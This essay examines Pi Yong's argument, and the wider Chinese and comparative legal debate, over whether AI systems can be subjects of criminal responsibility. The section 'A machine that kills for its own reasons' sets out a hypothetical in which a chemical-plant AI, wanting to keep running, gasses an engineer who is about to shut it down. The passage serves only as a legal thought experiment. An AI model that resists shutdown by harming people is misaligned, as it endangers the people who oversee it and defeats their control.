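# Pi Yong's argument that AI systems should not be subjects of criminal responsibility

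## Pi Yong and the Chinese debate on AI as a criminal

Pi Yong (皮勇) is a Chinese criminal law scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai. He argues that no artificial intelligence system, however autonomous, can commit a crime or deserve punishment for one, because AI is a product that people design, make, use and manage. When an AI system kills or injures someone, he wants criminal law to deal with people and companies, above all the producer.

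Pi studied engineering before law. Tongji University's page on him lists a first degree in communications and electronic engineering from Wuhan University, a master's in radio electronics from Sun Yat-sen University and a 2001 doctorate in criminal law from Wuhan. He worked at Wuhan until the end of 2020, with a postdoctoral stay at Renmin University of China and a year as a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg. His year in Germany is consistent with his writing, in which he argues at length with German jurists such as Thomas Weigend and Eric Hilgendorf.

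Pi makes the argument in three articles. The first, 人工智能刑事法治的基本问题 (roughly, "Basic Problems of AI and the Criminal Law"), appeared in the journal *Comparative Law Research* in 2018. Pi (2021), in *On the Criminal Law Issues of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, applied the position to medicine, arguing that medical AI cannot fully replace physicians and cannot be an independent subject of medical acts or medical crimes. Pi (2022), in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, an article on the criminal responsibility of producers of self-driving cars, compared even a car that needs no driver to a good breed of horse raised for transport. The account of the 2018 argument here relies on Pi's short restatement from 2022 and on a passage from the 2018 article quoted by Liu Renwen in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, a paper for a Sino-Japanese symposium on criminal law.

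### What Chinese law requires of a criminal

A subject of criminal responsibility (刑事责任主体) is an entity that can commit a crime and be blamed and punished for it by a court. Chinese law recognises two kinds. One is the natural person with capacity for criminal responsibility, which is the ability to understand the meaning of one's conduct and to control it. This capacity depends mostly on age and mental health. People are criminally responsible for any offence from the age of sixteen, and for a short list of grave offences from fourteen, or in rare cases twelve. Article 18 of the Criminal Law exempts mentally ill people who cause harm while unable to recognise or control what they are doing.

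The other kind is the "unit" (单位). Under Article 30, companies, enterprises, public institutions, state organs and other organisations are criminally responsible for offences that the law expressly extends to units. The 1979 criminal code did not include units. Liu Xianquan (2021), in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, the Japanese translation of a 2019 article on how criminal responsibility shifts as robots grow more capable, says one important reason was that the main penalties of the time, including death and imprisonment, did not suit an entity without a life. The 1997 code added units, with fines as their penalty. Advocates of AI responsibility rely on that precedent.

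Liu Renwen treats the capacity to recognise and control things as necessary but not sufficient for being a subject of criminal responsibility. On this point he quotes Pi, who pointed out in 2018 that animals also have this capacity, yet nobody counts them as criminals.

A subject with full capacity still commits no crime without a guilty state of mind. A person acts with intent if he knows that his conduct will cause harm and either wants that result or lets it happen. He is negligent if he should have foreseen the harm but carelessly failed to, or if he foresaw it but trusted too easily that it would not happen. Negligence is a crime only where a statute expressly says so, and it presupposes a duty of care, meaning a duty to foresee and avoid the harm. An engineer who ships braking software that he knows will fail, and does not care who gets hurt, acts with intent. One who skips a test that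 would have exposed the fault may be negligent. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, the law treats a resulting death as an accident and punishes no one.

These rules rest on the idea of culpability, the blame that attaches to a person who could have obeyed the law and did not. People answer only for their own blameworthy conduct. Liu Renwen explains how this principle creates the problem with AI. Suppose a machine's maker meets every reasonable product standard, but the machine goes on learning after it is sold and kills someone in a way no one could specifically have predicted. Punishing the maker would mean punishing without culpability, but if nobody is punished, there is what Liu calls a gap in responsibility, and one way to fill it is to blame the machine.

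### Weak and strong AI

For most Chinese criminal lawyers, whether an AI system could be a criminal at all depends on the kind of machine. Liu Xianquan divides robots into three levels. Ordinary robots, such as cash machines and factory arms, follow their programs and do not learn. Weak AI learns from data but stays within human design and purposes. Strong AI, which remains hypothetical, would decide and act with its own consciousness and will, and would therefore have its own capacity to recognise and control its conduct. Liu puts the "human" element at 10 to 30 per cent of an ordinary robot, perhaps 50 to 70 per cent of a weak AI and 90 per cent or more of a strong one. He offers no way of measuring this, so the figures are best read as illustration.

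This usage classes AI as weak or strong by whether it has a will, not by how skilled it is, so programs that beat the world's best go players count as weak AI, as do self-driving cars and surgical robots. The definition in Ye Liangfang (2019), *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), also considers breadth. Ye describes weak AI as lacking consciousness and will and being limited to problems in a particular field, whereas strong AI could do everything that people do, would be aware of itself and its surroundings, and could adjust its own aims. In 2019 the tests of will and breadth picked out the same machines, but they no longer do, because general-purpose models now work across a great many fields. That breadth looks like movement towards strong AI, but it doesn't change how the models are classed by will unless someone can show that they have one.

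Ye and Liu Renwen both report that the two sides hardly differ over weak AI, which both sides regard as the tool of whoever designed or used it. One exception, which Pi cites, is a 2018 article in which Lu Youxue and Dou Zezheng argued that a self-driving car could itself be guilty of the offence of causing a traffic accident. They proposed deleting its data, modifying its program or permanently destroying it as penalties. But the main dispute is about strong AI, and no such machine has yet been brought before a court.

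### The 2017 plan and the quarrel that followed

Official policy is much of the reason so many criminal lawyers took up this question at once. On 8 July 2017 the State Council, China's central government, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which made AI a matter of national strategy with goals in three stages. In the plan, the State Council also told officials to take the risks seriously, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and to speed up work on safety rules for self-driving cars, and it called for laws and ethical norms on AI generally. The lawyers could also draw on recent events. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a talking robot named Sophia in October 2017, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

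The scholarship that followed divides into roughly three camps. The first, led by Liu Xianquan of the East China University of Political Science and Law, would make strong AI a subject of criminal responsibility if it arrives. The second, which includes Pi, Ye and Liu Renwen, denies that AI should have that status at all. *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* (Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng, 2020) defends this position on legal and philosophical grounds. The third, whose sharpest advocate is Liu Yanhong of Southeast University, considers the whole question a false one.

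Those who deny that AI can be a criminal do so on different grounds. Ye complains that many of his allies show only that present-day AI falls short, which concedes that future AI might qualify. In his own "thorough" denial, he argues that a machine with a human mind is impossible in principle. In his 2022 restatement, Pi argues instead that people develop AI in order to use it, and must never allow it to form a free will outside human control and compete with them for interests and for power over society. He writes that granting it legal status first and then waiting to punish its "crimes" would get things backwards. Because Pi does not try to prove that a machine could never have a will, he does not need to predict what technology can achieve, which is an advantage over Ye. However, his position depends on people keeping to the prohibition.

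Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of the Anti-Intellectual Turn in Legal Research on AI"), criticized the literature as a whole. She observed that criminal law publications on AI had surged since 2017, probably because of the policy signal, and accused her colleagues of producing an academic bubble and applying the label "AI" to things that are not AI. Articles often opened with the industrial robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015. In her account, it was an ordinary automated machine, and if AI law covers that case, it must also cover tractor accidents. Some authors had included cash machines, which China has had since 1987. She considered Sophia's citizenship a publicity stunt and the problem of legal personality that jurists drew from it "thoroughly" false.

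Her deeper objection is to the method of scholars who propose a new legal subject for each new technology. She argues that they are giving policy advice and neglecting doctrine, the connected body of principles that lets lawyers solve new cases consistently. In her view, they are also legislating for a being that may never exist, and by the same logic they might as well prepare rules for extraterrestrials. If such a being did exist, with an intelligence above ours and a will of its own, she sees no reason why it would accept a statute that lawyers had drafted for it decades earlier.

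Liu Renwen answered that the criminal risks of AI are a "real problem", and that his opponent had gone from one extreme to the other. He cited the Volkswagen death, the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the Uber death, and a Chinese case from 2015 in which offenders used AI to defeat image-based login checks and steal personal information. He also disputed her appeal to restraint, the principle that criminal law should be the last resort. He argued that restraint guards against excessive punishment by the state, and does not oblige lawyers to keep the criminal law as narrow as possible when a new danger calls for expanding it. Where existing doctrine is inadequate, he said, scholars should help the legislature write better law.

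Liu Renwen's reply is right about risk but answers only part of Liu Yanhong's criticism. She herself wrote that any machine carries some danger, and that even a kitchen knife cuts people who misuse it. He lists the Volkswagen robot again without answering her point that it was not AI. None of his cases involves a machine with a will of its own, so they do not support the idea that a machine can be guilty. His argument does not need that support, because he also rejects the idea and would have the authorities neutralise a dangerous system as they would any dangerous object.

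Others have taken positions between the two camps. Yu Chong, in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, an article on corporate compliance and AI, dismisses much of the field as "science-fiction criminal law" but wants the law to judge developers' conduct more closely, a position close to Pi's. The dispute has continued, although Liu Yanhong expected it to die out. In November 2025, Wu Yisen's *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* criticized both main theories. Wu argues that those who would hold AI responsible cannot say at what point their theory should take effect, and that those who call AI a tool cannot fully account for its autonomy. Wu proposes treating AI as something that acts, in the criminal law's sense, but has no capacity for responsibility.

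### Whether criminal law should act at all

Pi disputes three versions of the view that criminal law should stay out of accidents caused by self-driving cars, a conclusion that someone might draw from the claim that machines cannot be criminals. Si Xiao and Cao Jianfeng looked to civil compensation and compulsory insurance. Wang Junming wrote that criminal law should not step in on its own initiative. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argued that a society that welcomes the convenience and safety of self-driving cars should also accept that a robot's unexpected behaviour will, perhaps very rarely, injure a random victim.

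Pi rejects all of this. He says the risks are not low, given how the technology works and how it has performed, and that the public will not trade life and health for convenience. His main argument is that a producer who faces only civil claims can estimate their cost and treat it as an operating expense, however serious the accidents. His example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in certain collisions. According to Pi, Ford knew of the defect but decided against a recall because it calculated that recalling and refitting the cars would cost far more than paying for injuries and repairs. He concludes that keeping criminal law out of such cases indulges producers who disregard public safety and eventually harms the industry as well.

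The argument about incentives is the stronger part of Pi's case. It doesn't depend on an estimate of how dangerous the cars are, only on the premise that some firms will pay for deaths if that is cheaper than preventing them. But one American car from the 1970s doesn't show how many firms would do this, and Pi does not consider whether insurers might discipline producers by raising their premiums. He is less convincing on the level of risk. He lists crashes and says that they are becoming more frequent and more serious, but he gives no accident rate for self-driving cars to compare with that of human drivers, even though he cites research attributing 90 per cent of crashes to human error. A reader who accepts the trade-off that Gless and her co-authors describe would want that comparison before changing their mind.

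Pi agrees with Liu Yanhong that prosecuting a robot makes no sense, but disagrees with her about whether existing law is adequate. She holds that AI leaves basic doctrine unchanged, and that lawyers only have to work out how to apply it in new settings, for example how technology alters the duty of care that people owe. Pi thinks the existing offences will not be enough, however they are interpreted. Traditional traffic law divides responsibility between the producer, who must build a safe car, and the driver, who must handle it safely on the road. When a car has no driver, nobody bears the driver's share of that responsibility.

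## Free will and culpability

Pi does not set out his case against AI criminals as a formal argument. In his 2022 article it takes up a few sentences, with a reference back to 2018 for the rest. Put in order, Pi's sentences give four steps:

1. Blame presupposes a being that understands norms and governs itself by its own will. (Reconstruction.)
2. An AI system that learns and decides on its own is not, for that reason alone, such a being. (Reconstruction.)
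3. People develop AI in order to use it, and would never allow it to form a free consciousness and will beyond human control. (Close to Pi's own words.)
4. Criminal law should therefore not give such a being legal status and then wait to punish its "crimes". (Close to Pi's own words.)

Pi takes his argument about understanding from Horst Eidenmüller, a German jurist he quotes. Eidenmüller holds that following a rule requires understanding it, and that robots have no such understanding. He also thinks legal personality belongs with humans because only they can understand rights and responsibilities. Pi says most scholars reason this way, and he agrees with them. The argument about will is inferred from Pi's statement that people must keep machines from having a free consciousness and will. Pi accepts that self-driving cars learn, analyse and decide for themselves, but he still calls them means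 of transport.

### Whether blame needs free will

Most criminal lawyers would accept the premise about blame. *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability* (Fenyk, 2026) describes the role of the will in the Czech criminal code. The code distinguishes intent from negligence by what the offender willed, counts behaviour as conduct only if it expresses a will, and treats a person who cannot control his actions as legally insane. Fenyk, a former vice-president of the Czech Constitutional Court, concludes that AI systems cannot be directly liable and that the people who create, control and monitor them should be.

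Sun Wanhuai, who teaches at the same Shanghai university as Liu Xianquan, thinks free will is a much weaker foundation for culpability than it looks. In *一种“甜蜜的错觉”* ("A 'Sweet Illusion'"), he says scholars assume free will without arguing for it. He points out that Samuel Pufendorf, the seventeenth-century jurist, never defined it and never denied determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. He finds a similar weakness in Kant's view that people suffer retribution because they are free, since the threat of retribution changes what they choose. Sun considers free will an assumption but thinks the pressures that determine conduct are often real. He therefore argues that a court should ask how far circumstances determined an act and how much freedom the person had.

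If Sun is right, Pi cannot exclude machines merely by saying that they have no free will, since people may not have it either. But that doesn't make a machine responsible. Sun keeps the principle that punishment requires responsibility and ties it to dignity and freedom as basic values. His only remark about machines is that the free will of AI is more a matter for AI itself to discuss.

Criminal lawyers have tried to do without the idea of free will before. Fenyk describes how Enrico Ferri, a leader of the nineteenth-century Italian positivist school, attributed crime to biology, climate and poverty, and wanted the law to assess how dangerous an offender was rather than how guilty. Such a court could easily deal with a dangerous robot, but it would not be blaming the robot, just as an inspector who takes a lift out of service does not blame the lift.

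Nezu Koki offers a more direct challenge in *AIの刑事責任* ("The Criminal Responsibility of AI"), his doctoral thesis at Chuo University in Japan. Opponents of AI responsibility argue that machines lack, for example, moral reflection or the ability to respond to norms. Nezu thinks these objections all amount to saying that AI has no free will, and suspects that his opponents avoid saying so plainly because brain research has raised the same doubt about people. He answers them with compatibilism, the view that a person can be responsible even if determinism is true.

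Nezu's main example comes from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. B has already decided to kill C. A, who does not know this, orders B to kill C and makes a threat so severe that B would have obeyed even if he had been unwilling. B then kills C for his own reasons, as he had planned. B could not have avoided the killing, but the threat played no part in it, and few people would excuse him. The three philosophers conclude that responsibility depends on whether the act was the agent's own. Nezu infers that a machine does not escape responsibility merely because its program left it no alternative.

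Nezu uses the example only to defeat the simple objection that a programmed thing can never be responsible, and it does so. It doesn't show that anything a machine does is the machine's own act, because B is an ordinary man with an ordinary motive. As Fenyk notes, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the agent be able to respond to reasons. Pi could accept this and restate his premise without relying on free will, by saying that blame presupposes a being that can understand what the law forbids and treat the prohibition as a reason. This version is easier to defend, but a machine might conceivably meet its requirements, and it would not need a conscience to do so. Nezu observes that, on the prevailing Japanese theory, a person who broke the law is blameworthy if he could have obeyed it merely from fear of punishment.

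### Whether a machine could recognise and control its conduct

In a 2019 article, Liu Xianquan argues that a robot with strong AI would be able to understand its conduct, control it and decide whether to act. In Liu's account, the robot would take in the facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears" and judge the nature and consequences of its conduct by the ethical and legal norms in its program. Its speed and computing power would let it control what it did, and a system modelled on the human brain would let it decide whether to act.

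Liu Xianquan's second argument compares robots with companies. A company has no existence apart from its members, and its will is their collective will. A strong robot would be an individual with a will of its own, so he considers it closer to a natural person than a company is. If the 1997 code could admit companies, he sees no reason to exclude such a robot. He also cites a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but that proposal concerned who should compensate for damage a robot causes, not criminal guilt.

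Liu's conclusion about capacity nearly follows from his definition of strong AI, since a machine with a will of its own could presumably control its conduct. He still needs to show that a machine with legal norms in its program understands them, which Eidenmüller denies. Liu's broad use of the word "recognise" doesn't help. He says that a cash machine comparing a password with the bank's record is exercising a function of the human brain, and that someone who withdraws money with another person's card has deceived the machine. A machine can recognise a password in that sense without understanding anything about theft.

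Pi remarks that animals can also recognise and control things. This is an effective objection if recognition means as little as it does when Liu applies the term to cash machines. It is less effective against the robot Liu imagines, because that robot could tell that the law forbids biting, which a dog cannot do.

Five years later, Liu Xianquan (2024) went further, arguing in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成*, an article on generative AI and capacity for criminal responsibility, that systems such as ChatGPT may be presumed to have free will. Such a system is not human, has no life or human brain, and cannot undergo any existing penalty, but in his view these facts do not prove that it can never be a subject of criminal responsibility. He borrows Kant's distinction between the causality of nature, which governs things from outside, and the causality of freedom, by which a being governs itself under the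 moral law. He reasons that generative AI, like people, may be subject to both, so it may be presumed to have free will and may meet the most essential condition for responsibility.

The argument assumes what it needs to prove. If a system really is subject to the moral law in Kant's sense, it is free, but Liu suggests only that it might be, which is a poor basis for a presumption that a conviction might rest on. The article also fits badly with his 2019 scheme, which defined weak AI by its lack of an independent will, because he still classes ChatGPT as weak AI. The two can be reconciled if the presumption applies only to ChatGPT's more advanced successors, but then it adds little to what he had already said about strong AI.

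AI's performance led some jurists to take claims of AI responsibility seriously. In *AI責任肯定論の動向*, a survey of theories that favour AI responsibility, Nezu (2022) recalls that writers around 2014 treated the subject as a thought experiment. They did not believe that AI could be responsible, but noticed how few arguments there were against it. Attitudes changed with deep learning and a 2015 image-recognition contest in which AI scored 95.1 per cent and people scored 94.9 per cent. Such results do not affect Pi's position, because labelling photographs better than a person does is not evidence that a machine understands a prohibition.

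The AI agents of 2026 are a harder case because they carry out long tasks with little supervision and can explain a rule, apply it to new facts and give reasons for an exception. Anyone who repeats Eidenmüller's claim that robots do not understand rules now has to say what understanding involves beyond these abilities. Fenyk classes ChatGPT as "non-autonomous" because it needs active input from a person, but that classification no longer fits a model that works for hours on a single instruction. None of this shows that an agent has a will of its own, and Pi's claim that learning and deciding are not enough for blame still stands. But its defenders can no longer support it by pointing to what machines visibly fail to do.

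### What people would allow, and what could arise

Pi's premise about control is that people "could not possibly allow" (绝不可能允许) AI to form a free will outside their control. This makes more sense as a claim about what people should permit than as a forecast, which would be doubtful because people allow many things that turn out badly for them. Elsewhere in the article, Pi supplies a way to enforce this limit. He would require producers of self-driving cars to keep their algorithms closed, block any change that has not passed a lawful review, and prevent the system from learning and deciding on its own once it is in use. He proposes these duties for road safety, but a ban on AI forming an independent will would in practice involve the same duties.

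Ye Liangfang makes the much stronger claim that machines will never have any capacity to control their conduct, so there is nothing to ban. He argues that consciousness can neither arise inside a machine nor enter it from outside, and he considers three proposed routes to it. He says that copying the brain will fail because the brain is too complex, and that giving a machine an algorithm for curiosity, so that it learns as a child does, would produce more brute-force computing but no real curiosity. Connecting brains to computers, he says, has so far only given people a way to operate machines. Ye adds that even if scientists one day explained consciousness, they could not build it into silicon, because human consciousness forms as a person grows up, a process machines do not go through.

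If Ye were right, nobody would need to worry about strong AI as a criminal. But he also says that scientists know very little about how consciousness arises, and that nobody has even a theory of its origin. Someone who accepts this should be unsure whether a machine could be conscious, yet Ye is certain that it could not. His argument about intelligence has held up less well. He wrote that machines only copy old knowledge and that no theoretical or technical path leads them to new knowledge, but AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

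Ye also argues that the optimists contradict themselves when they say both that AI will decide for itself and that people can always switch it off. He reasons that a machine people can switch off has no free will. This confuses having a will with being beyond anyone's control. A prisoner whose guards can stop him at any moment still has a will and can still commit a crime. The distinction is also a problem for Pi, because he rules out a will that people do not control but doesn't discuss a machine that has a will and remains under control. Such a machine might be very useful to a company.

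Pi avoids Ye's burden of proof, but his argument has a gap, because something that people will not permit may still arise. Ye mentions the prohibition on human cloning as a model for restricting AI. If someone broke that prohibition and a cloned child was born, the child would be a person and, on growing up, could commit crimes like anyone else. A court could use the ban to decide how to treat the scientist, but not to determine the clone's status.

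Pi's own account of the technology makes the gap harder to dismiss. He concedes that once a car's learning function is open, the producer cannot control how its algorithm changes after delivery, and he calls the decision-making of such systems unforeseeable and uncontrollable. His example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that "went bad" on its first day online by learning from its users. Tay is evidence that machines escape control, but not that they acquire a will, since it picked up its users' remarks and had no aims that anyone has identified. Still, if developers cannot foresee what a system will learn, they can hardly promise that it will never acquire one. Commercial pressure makes that promise harder to keep. Pi says that people build AI to use it, and an agent that needs less supervision is more useful, so the purpose that is supposed to keep AI under control also gives people a reason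 to loosen that control.

### A machine that kills for its own reasons

Suppose a company trains an AI system to run a chemical plant. The company meets every safety standard, locks the code and tests the system for months. The system still develops a desire to keep running, which nobody intended or could have foreseen. It learns that an engineer is about to shut it down. It knows that killing her would be a crime, considers other ways of stopping her, and releases gas into the room where she is working.

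Ye would say that this cannot happen. Liu Xianquan would prosecute the system, and if someone at the company had joined the plan, he would treat that person and the system as accomplices. Nezu would count the system as a free third party and so would not attribute the death to the makers. He describes AI responsibility as a theoretical fiction meant to protect makers and users from punishment for what they could not control, and he leaves open whether the machine itself should be punished. Wu would also recognise the system as having acted, but would not give it any capacity for responsibility.

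Pi's view is still that criminal law should have no place for such a system, but the reasons that supported this conclusion for ordinary AI do not apply here. The system understands the law and acts on its own will, so it meets the condition for blame that the reconstruction ascribes to him. His point that the abilities to learn and decide are not enough no longer excludes it, because it does more than learn and decide. It has a will even though people did not permit it to have one. Comparing it to a well-bred horse does not support his conclusion either, since a horse does not know that killing is a crime. On Pi's view, the authorities would presumably shut the system down without a trial and look for a person who had breached a duty. If they found none, nobody would be guilty of the engineer's death.

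Pi could defend that result in two ways. One is to treat criminal status as something the legislature grants for policy reasons, as it did with companies in 1997. A legislature could then refuse it even to a machine with a mind, because recognising machine criminals would encourage people to build them or give producers someone else to blame. In support of the second worry, Pi quotes a 2018 article in which Ye and Ma Luyao argue that treating AI as a criminal by legal fiction would worsen what they call "organised irresponsibility". This worry is serious, and it applies particularly to Nezu's proposal, which is meant to relieve producers. But this defence makes criminal status depend on policy rather than on free will and understanding, so Pi would have to justify the exclusion by its consequences.

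Pi's other defence is that a self-driving car cannot logically be both the thing that the law guards against and one of the parties responsible for guarding against it. But the law treats human drivers as a danger to others and also holds them responsible for avoiding that danger, so being dangerous does not in itself prevent a machine from having duties. The policy defence is better, and it depends heavily on whether punishing the system would achieve anything.

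## Punishment and the status of AI as a tool

None of the penalties in the Chinese criminal code fits a machine, which has no life and, under current law, no liberty, property or political rights to take away. Opponents of AI responsibility give this as a reason not to hold machines criminally responsible. Liu Xianquan replies that a legislature first decides what is a crime and then finds a penalty for it, as China's did with companies. He therefore proposes new penalties for strong AI.

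### Penalties for a machine

Liu Xianquan proposes three penalties for an AI system that exists only as software. Deleting data would remove the information the system needs to commit an offence, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. Changing the program would limit the system's ability to learn and gather data, so that it could act only within human control. Deleting the whole program would be its death penalty. The state could confine a robot with a body while technicians reloaded ethical and legal norms into it, and would destroy it if it did not reform.

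The second of these penalties, changing the program, is strange because it would turn an offender back into a tool. Liu Xianquan himself says that it takes away the robot's independent capacity to recognise and control its conduct, which only death does among human penalties, and he had relied on that capacity to make the robot a subject of criminal responsibility.

Jurists usually justify punishment as retribution, which gives offenders what they deserve, or as prevention. General prevention means punishing an offender so that others do not offend, and special prevention means punishing him so that he does not reoffend. Gabriel Hallevy, a leading advocate of criminal liability for AI, abandons retribution as a justification for punishing AI. In Nezu's summary, he compares punishing a machine to kicking a car that will not start, which may calm the person kicking but does not make the car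 suffer. The same objection applies to deleting data, changing the program and destroying the machine.

The German jurist Lasse Quarck, whom Nezu also discusses, denies that punishment has to hurt. In his example, a homeless man who gets himself jailed to spend the winter in a heated cell has still been punished. Quarck thinks the essential feature of punishment is official disapproval of what the offender did. Gaede, also German, takes a similar view but requires an offender who can understand the disapproval. The homeless man meets this condition, because he understands his sentence even if he welcomes it. But a deleted program understands nothing, and a rewritten one may no longer be the system that offended.

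On general prevention, Ye follows Jeremy Bentham and Anselm von Feuerbach, who thought the threat of punishment deters crime when the expected pain outweighs the expected pleasure. A machine without feelings takes no pleasure in crime and does not fear deletion. Ye dismisses programmed emotions as more computation, and Hallevy also rejects deterrence for machines because they feel no pain.

But deterrence may not require feelings. The imagined system at the chemical plant wanted to keep running, so it would have a reason to avoid any offence that led to its deletion. Another German jurist, Kai Cornelius, thinks punishment could serve general prevention if punishing one AI influenced others like it. According to Nezu, Cornelius says that today's systems do not meet the conditions for this, and that a punishable system would need a built-in function that made it avoid an act once a court had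 punished it. A developer who could build that function could presumably also make the system avoid the act from the start, without waiting for an offence.

Quarck's more practical idea is to reprogram the offending system and send the correction to every system on the same network. Nezu objects that this would "punish" machines that had done nothing, whereas modern criminal law does not punish one person for another's crime. Reprogramming would certainly prevent accidents, but software companies already do the same thing when they issue an update.

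Special prevention is the only aim of punishment that clearly works on an AI system. Deleting data may stop one kind of offence until the system learns it again, changing the program has a deeper effect, and destruction is final if no copy survives. Hallevy therefore rests his case on rehabilitation, which for a machine means improving how it learns, and on disabling the machine if that fails. Nezu answers that none of this needs to be called punishment, since an ordinary safety measure would do. He adds that reprogramming is brainwashing in human terms, and raises the same problems as forcing sex offenders to take drugs that suppress their desire. Penalizing a machine without a mind therefore amounts to repairing it, but a decent legal system would hesitate to use the most effective penalties on a machine that had one.

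### Waiting for the offence

Pi argues that it is backwards to grant AI legal status and then wait for it to offend, and directs this objection at special prevention in particular. Engineers can delete data, change a program or shut a system down before anyone gets hurt. The state generally has to wait for a person to offend, since it may not lock up an adult merely because he might kill someone one day. That restraint protects his liberty, which a product does not have.

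The objection is convincing for any system that is only a product, but less convincing for a machine with a mind. Gaede argues that denying rights to a rational, autonomous AI because people made it for their own use is discrimination between species and resembles a defence of slavery. If he is right, engineers could not rewrite such a machine at will, and respecting it would partly mean waiting for it to commit an offence before intervening. Nezu replies that a self-driving car with that standing might refuse a journey because it was tired, and people could then no longer use it. Pi gives a similar reason for saying that people must never let such a machine come into being.

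Pi also says that making AI a criminal subject would only damage the coherence of criminal law, but he doesn't explain how. Ye gives more detail, concluding that a proposal to punish AI with forced "amnesia" would rewrite the concepts of crime, punishment and offender all at once. Hallevy provides a better example, although he meant it to show the opposite. He would treat a learning system as a minor until its abilities matured, and allow an insanity defence if a fault in its software or hardware had disturbed its judgement. The same fault would then excuse the machine and be the main evidence against its producer. Still, the criminal code survived the addition of companies, so some strain on its concepts is not a decisive objection to adding AI.

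Pi argues that a car cannot be both the risk and the party guarding against it. This is more useful as a warning about who would escape blame than as a point of logic. The phrase he quotes from Ye and Ma Luyao, "organised irresponsibility", comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who used it for dangers that so many people and institutions contribute to that nobody is held responsible for them. Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Legal Status of AI"), gives the example of a pet. If it were a legal subject, its owner could set aside a sum as the pet's own property, then tell a passer-by who was bitten that he could claim no more than that sum.

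A producer could use a guilty machine in the same way. Legislators could prevent this by punishing both, as Chinese law already does with a company and the managers responsible for its offence. The danger is greater where the producer was merely careless and the machine appears to have made the decision, because a court that has found the machine guilty has less reason to investigate the producer.

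### The horse and the instrument

Pi would instead treat AI as a thing. He compares it to a well-bred horse, and applies the comparison even to cars at Level 5, the highest level of automation. The comparison works well against the view that learning and moving independently are enough for criminal responsibility, because nobody prosecutes a horse, even though it watches the road, learns from its riders and sometimes bolts.

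Western Europe has records of more than two hundred animal trials between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Ye recounts that in 1522 a church court in Autun, France, tried rats for eating the district's barley, and that a lawyer defended them successfully. Some scholars cite such trials as evidence that a legal system can make anything a defendant. Ye answers that people held them because they believed the trials worked, and stopped when they lost that belief. A rat cannot connect a verdict with the barley it ate, and other rats learn nothing from the verdict.

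Feng explains the limit with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee beaten for taking another's banana learns that it cannot take bananas, but not that it ought not to. She thinks a robot would learn the same way, by associating some actions with permission and others with penalties. Her view is plausible for a system that only adjusts to rewards, but harder to maintain for one that can explain why a rule exists.

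Later in the same article, Pi compares a person who takes over a partly automated car in an emergency to someone taking the reins from a coachman who is about to faint. Here the driving system is the coachman, not the horse. Unlike the horse comparison, this one shows that a fully self-driving car replaces the rider or driver that a horse on the road normally has, though it does not change the car's legal status.

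Pi regards the self-driving car as a thing, so he rejects Jiang Su's suggestion that people who deliberately cause harm with one be treated as indirect perpetrators. An indirect perpetrator commits a crime through someone who is not responsible, called an innocent agent, for example by sending a small child to steal. Pi objects that applying this doctrine treats the car as a conscious being that merely lacks responsibility. If a killer controls the car, it is his instrument, like a knife, and he has committed the murder himself. The killer is guilty under either view, so the disagreement is mainly about concepts. Liu Xianquan, by contrast, says that someone who knowingly exploits a flaw in today's AI to commit a crime may be an indirect perpetrator.

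The doctrine matters more in cases of negligence. Chu Chencheng wrote that a driving system and the person in the driver's seat might be jointly negligent. Pi rejects this because it requires two negligent parties and a car cannot be one of them. He also rejects Yang Ning's suggestion that the person in the seat might be guilty of negligently supervising or managing the system. In the strict sense, supervisory negligence is a superior's failure to prevent a subordinate's carelessness, and a machine cannot be careless in the legal sense.

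That reply does not fully answer Yang, who had called the system a special kind of thing and not a person. But Pi also argues that managerial negligence presupposes authority over equipment or staff, whereas watching the road and taking the wheel is hands-on work. A person who breaches a legal duty to take over would still answer for his own negligence.

The word "tool" covers two different situations here. A murderer who steers a car into his victim intends the death, but when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a routine trip, nobody intended the collision. Pi himself says that ordinary users neither control the car's algorithm nor foresee what it will do in an emergency. Calling the car a tool in the routine case means only that it is not a defendant. This doesn't settle who, if anyone, is to blame, especially when even the maker could not predict what the car would do.

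### Why companies are different

Courts punish companies even though companies feel nothing, which is a problem for the argument that machines cannot be criminals because they feel nothing. Feng reports that Hallevy sees no substantial legal difference between holding a company criminally liable and doing the same to an AI, and that he thinks robots should be subject to human law if companies are.

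Ye replies that people both decide on a company's crimes and bear the punishment for them. Shareholders' meetings and boards make the company's decisions, with human motives, and a fine costs the shareholders money, which encourages them to improve how the company is run. Feng adds that lawyers attribute the acts of a company's representatives to the company. A robot has no human representative whose acts could be attributed to it, and if lawyers connect a robot with people at all, they attribute the robot's acts to those people.

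This reply also weakens Liu Xianquan's claim that a strong robot, as an individual with its own will, deserves criminal status more than a company does. Fining a company can work because it is not an individual and the people behind it do not want to lose money. If a court fined a robot that had a bank account, the loss would fall on its owner, whom the court could have fined directly if he was at fault. The outcome would differ only if the robot owned its money independently and cared about keeping it.

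The reply leaves open the possibility that a machine could be a criminal. As Nezu points out, company liability shows that a defendant need not be human, but it gives no positive reason to include AI. A machine with a will of its own would have to qualify on other grounds, and how a fine affects shareholders would then be irrelevant.

### Between a criminal and a tool

Wu Yisen tries to keep what is useful in both theories by separating the ability to act from the ability to bear responsibility. Under the social theory of action, conduct is an act if it has social significance. Wu would therefore count an AI's behaviour as an act if the system had autonomous awareness at the time and the behaviour had the same social significance as a human act. A court would then examine the AI's part in the offence as it examines each person's part in a crime committed by several people. Unless legislation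 makes AI responsible, the people or companies behind it would bear liability in its place.

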